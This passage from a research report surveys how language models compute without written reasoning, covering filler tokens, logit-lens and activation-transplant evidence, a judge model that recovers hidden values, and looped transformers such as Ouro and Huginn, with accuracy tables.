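A model can also write or receive meaningless tokens before its answer, instead of writing out its reasoning or answering directly. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put rows of dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between the question and the answer. These filler tokens improved the accuracy of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on several tasks.

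| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name that must first be recalled | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations are closest to the problems in this report. In one of them, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones on a task with one fact, and filler before the question didn't help at all. A later model, Kimi K2.5, could produce the filler itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

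Filler dots contain no written results, so they only add positions and don't raise the number of dependent steps the layers can carry out. Logit lens results fit this. With filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, but spread over many positions. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it, as in Kudo and colleagues' experiments.

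On problems that required adding two facts, the first addend was readable at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, both addends were still readable but the sum was not, so it seems to have recalled the facts but failed to add them.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the dots contain. They transplanted the stored keys and values, which later tokens read through attention, from one problem into another at the filler positions only. For the equations, the paired problems had the same arithmetic but different middle values (81 in the example). The transplant moved the donor problem's answer from rank 236 to rank 15 among the possible next tokens, but the model wrote that answer in only 6.4% of cases. It more often wrote a new answer that belonged to neither problem.

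The low rate is understandable, since the rest of the prompt still contains the original problem. However, the output would be the same whether the dots carried the donor's middle value or its finished answer, so this test can't show which they carry. The task of adding two facts provides better evidence. With 50 dots, transplanting all the filler raised the donor's answer by 70 ranks when the first addend differed. Transplanting only the 12 positions where that addend was often readable raised it by 65, and transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12. The addends are therefore probably located where the lens shows them.

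### What the judge adds

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers, subtracted the average over all problems to remove tokens that always score highly, and added up what remained. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens, but not the question or the answer, to another language model, the judge, and asked it what the first model had been thinking about. The table gives the share of correctly answered problems in which both addends were among the top two numbers or the judge's top two guesses.

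| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest two numbers, no judge | 35.2% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Judge, with only the numbers in the list | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Judge, with random numbers in place of both addends | 39.2% | 28.2% |

The third row shows that the judge gains its advantage from words in the list, such as the names of elements. In the last row, the judge still named both addends in 39.2% of DeepSeek's problems after the researchers removed them, presumably because a judge that sees "tungsten" knows the atomic number is 74. This result doesn't quite support the conclusion Brauer and colleagues draw from the two controls, that the judge selects among numbers in the list rather than supplying them itself. So the 82.3% measures how well an outsider can reconstruct the calculation, which is useful for monitoring a model, but it overstates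 how often both numbers are themselves readable.

The equations avoid this problem because their meaningless variable names give the judge no clues. For the equations, the middle value was among the top two numbers in 82.1% of DeepSeek's correct answers without a judge, and the judge raised this only to 82.6%. This is the study's clearest result for unwritten arithmetic.

### Models that loop instead of writing

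Some models are designed to reason longer without producing text. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. Unlike filler, each extra loop adds depth, so each loop can use results from the one before it. In theory, such a model could perform one step of a chain of thought per loop.

There is little evidence that existing looped models compute intermediate values in their loops. Huginn is a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. According to Merin, Lu and colleagues found in 2025 that its accuracy on direct answers stays flat however many loops it runs, and that the logit lens shows no intermediate values, though that method may have missed them.

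Merin looked for an unwritten value in Ouro-1.4B, which can run its layers up to four times. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and then uses 13, so the intermediate value is 60 and the answer is 47. Merin examined the activation at the 4 in 47, just before the model writes the 7. In a later set of problems, Merin applied the operation swap to the first step.

The signal did follow the operation, since the required result always explained more of the remaining variance than the result of the other operation. But it always explained less than 1%, compared with 11 to 15% for values that ordinary models are about to write. The activation may contain a sum that the model computed on the way to the answer, or just a mixture of the answer and the last operand, because we can also get the last digit of 60 by adding the 13 back to the 47.

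Interventions have not settled whether Ouro uses the intermediate value. Changing the supposed sum during the first three loops changed the digit the model wrote in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random change. The same intervention on the answer worked in 91% of pairs. Merin also found no clear sign of a running total before the model had read the last operand.

A different approach is to train an ordinary model to replace its written steps with latent tokens, which are vectors that it never turns into words. Zhu, Wang and Sui, cited by Brauer and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificial tasks. They found that the model used the intermediate values in its written chain and that trained latent tokens could store these values instead. This makes it plausible that a model can learn to keep steps in such vectors, at least when the training tasks have well-defined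 steps.

### How much arithmetic works without writing

A model that fails a problem without written steps may never have computed the intermediate values, which limits what any of these methods can find. The table lists accuracy for direct answers without filler.

| Model | Task | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-step equations with single digits | 77.8% | 100% |
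| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 19.8% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 8.7% | 84.6% |
| Ouro-1.4B, four loops | GSM8K | 23.0% | 75–77% |
| Huginn, 32 loops | GSM8K | 5.5% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | System of equations | 31% | – |

The rows come from different prompts and test sets, so small differences between models mean little. On GSM8K, the drop from answers with written reasoning to direct answers is too large to be explained by differences in prompts and test sets. GSM8K problems usually take several steps, and the model first has to find the operands in a story.

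Looping closes little of this gap. On 200 problems, Ouro's direct accuracy was 6.5% after one loop, 20.0% after two and 23.0% after four. Most of the improvement came with the second loop, but Ouro also improves at that point on tests without arithmetic, perhaps because its output after one loop is poor. The gain from the second loop to the fourth was small enough to be due to chance.

Larger models have more layers, and the models in the table are all openly available ones that the strongest current systems have surpassed. For closed models, Brauer and colleagues cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt, who found that Gemini 3 Pro and recent Claude models also benefit from filler. On questions that require three facts in a row, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Those questions test recall rather than arithmetic, but the result shows that a single direct answer can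 understate what a model can do without writing out its steps.

Direct accuracy can also overstate how much a model computes without written reasoning. Merin tested Ouro on 100 published GSM8K problems and on 500 variants of them with new names and numbers. After four loops, it solved 18.0% of the originals but only 9.2% of the variants. Harder numbers in the variants may explain some of the difference, but the model may also have remembered some of its correct direct answers from its training data.
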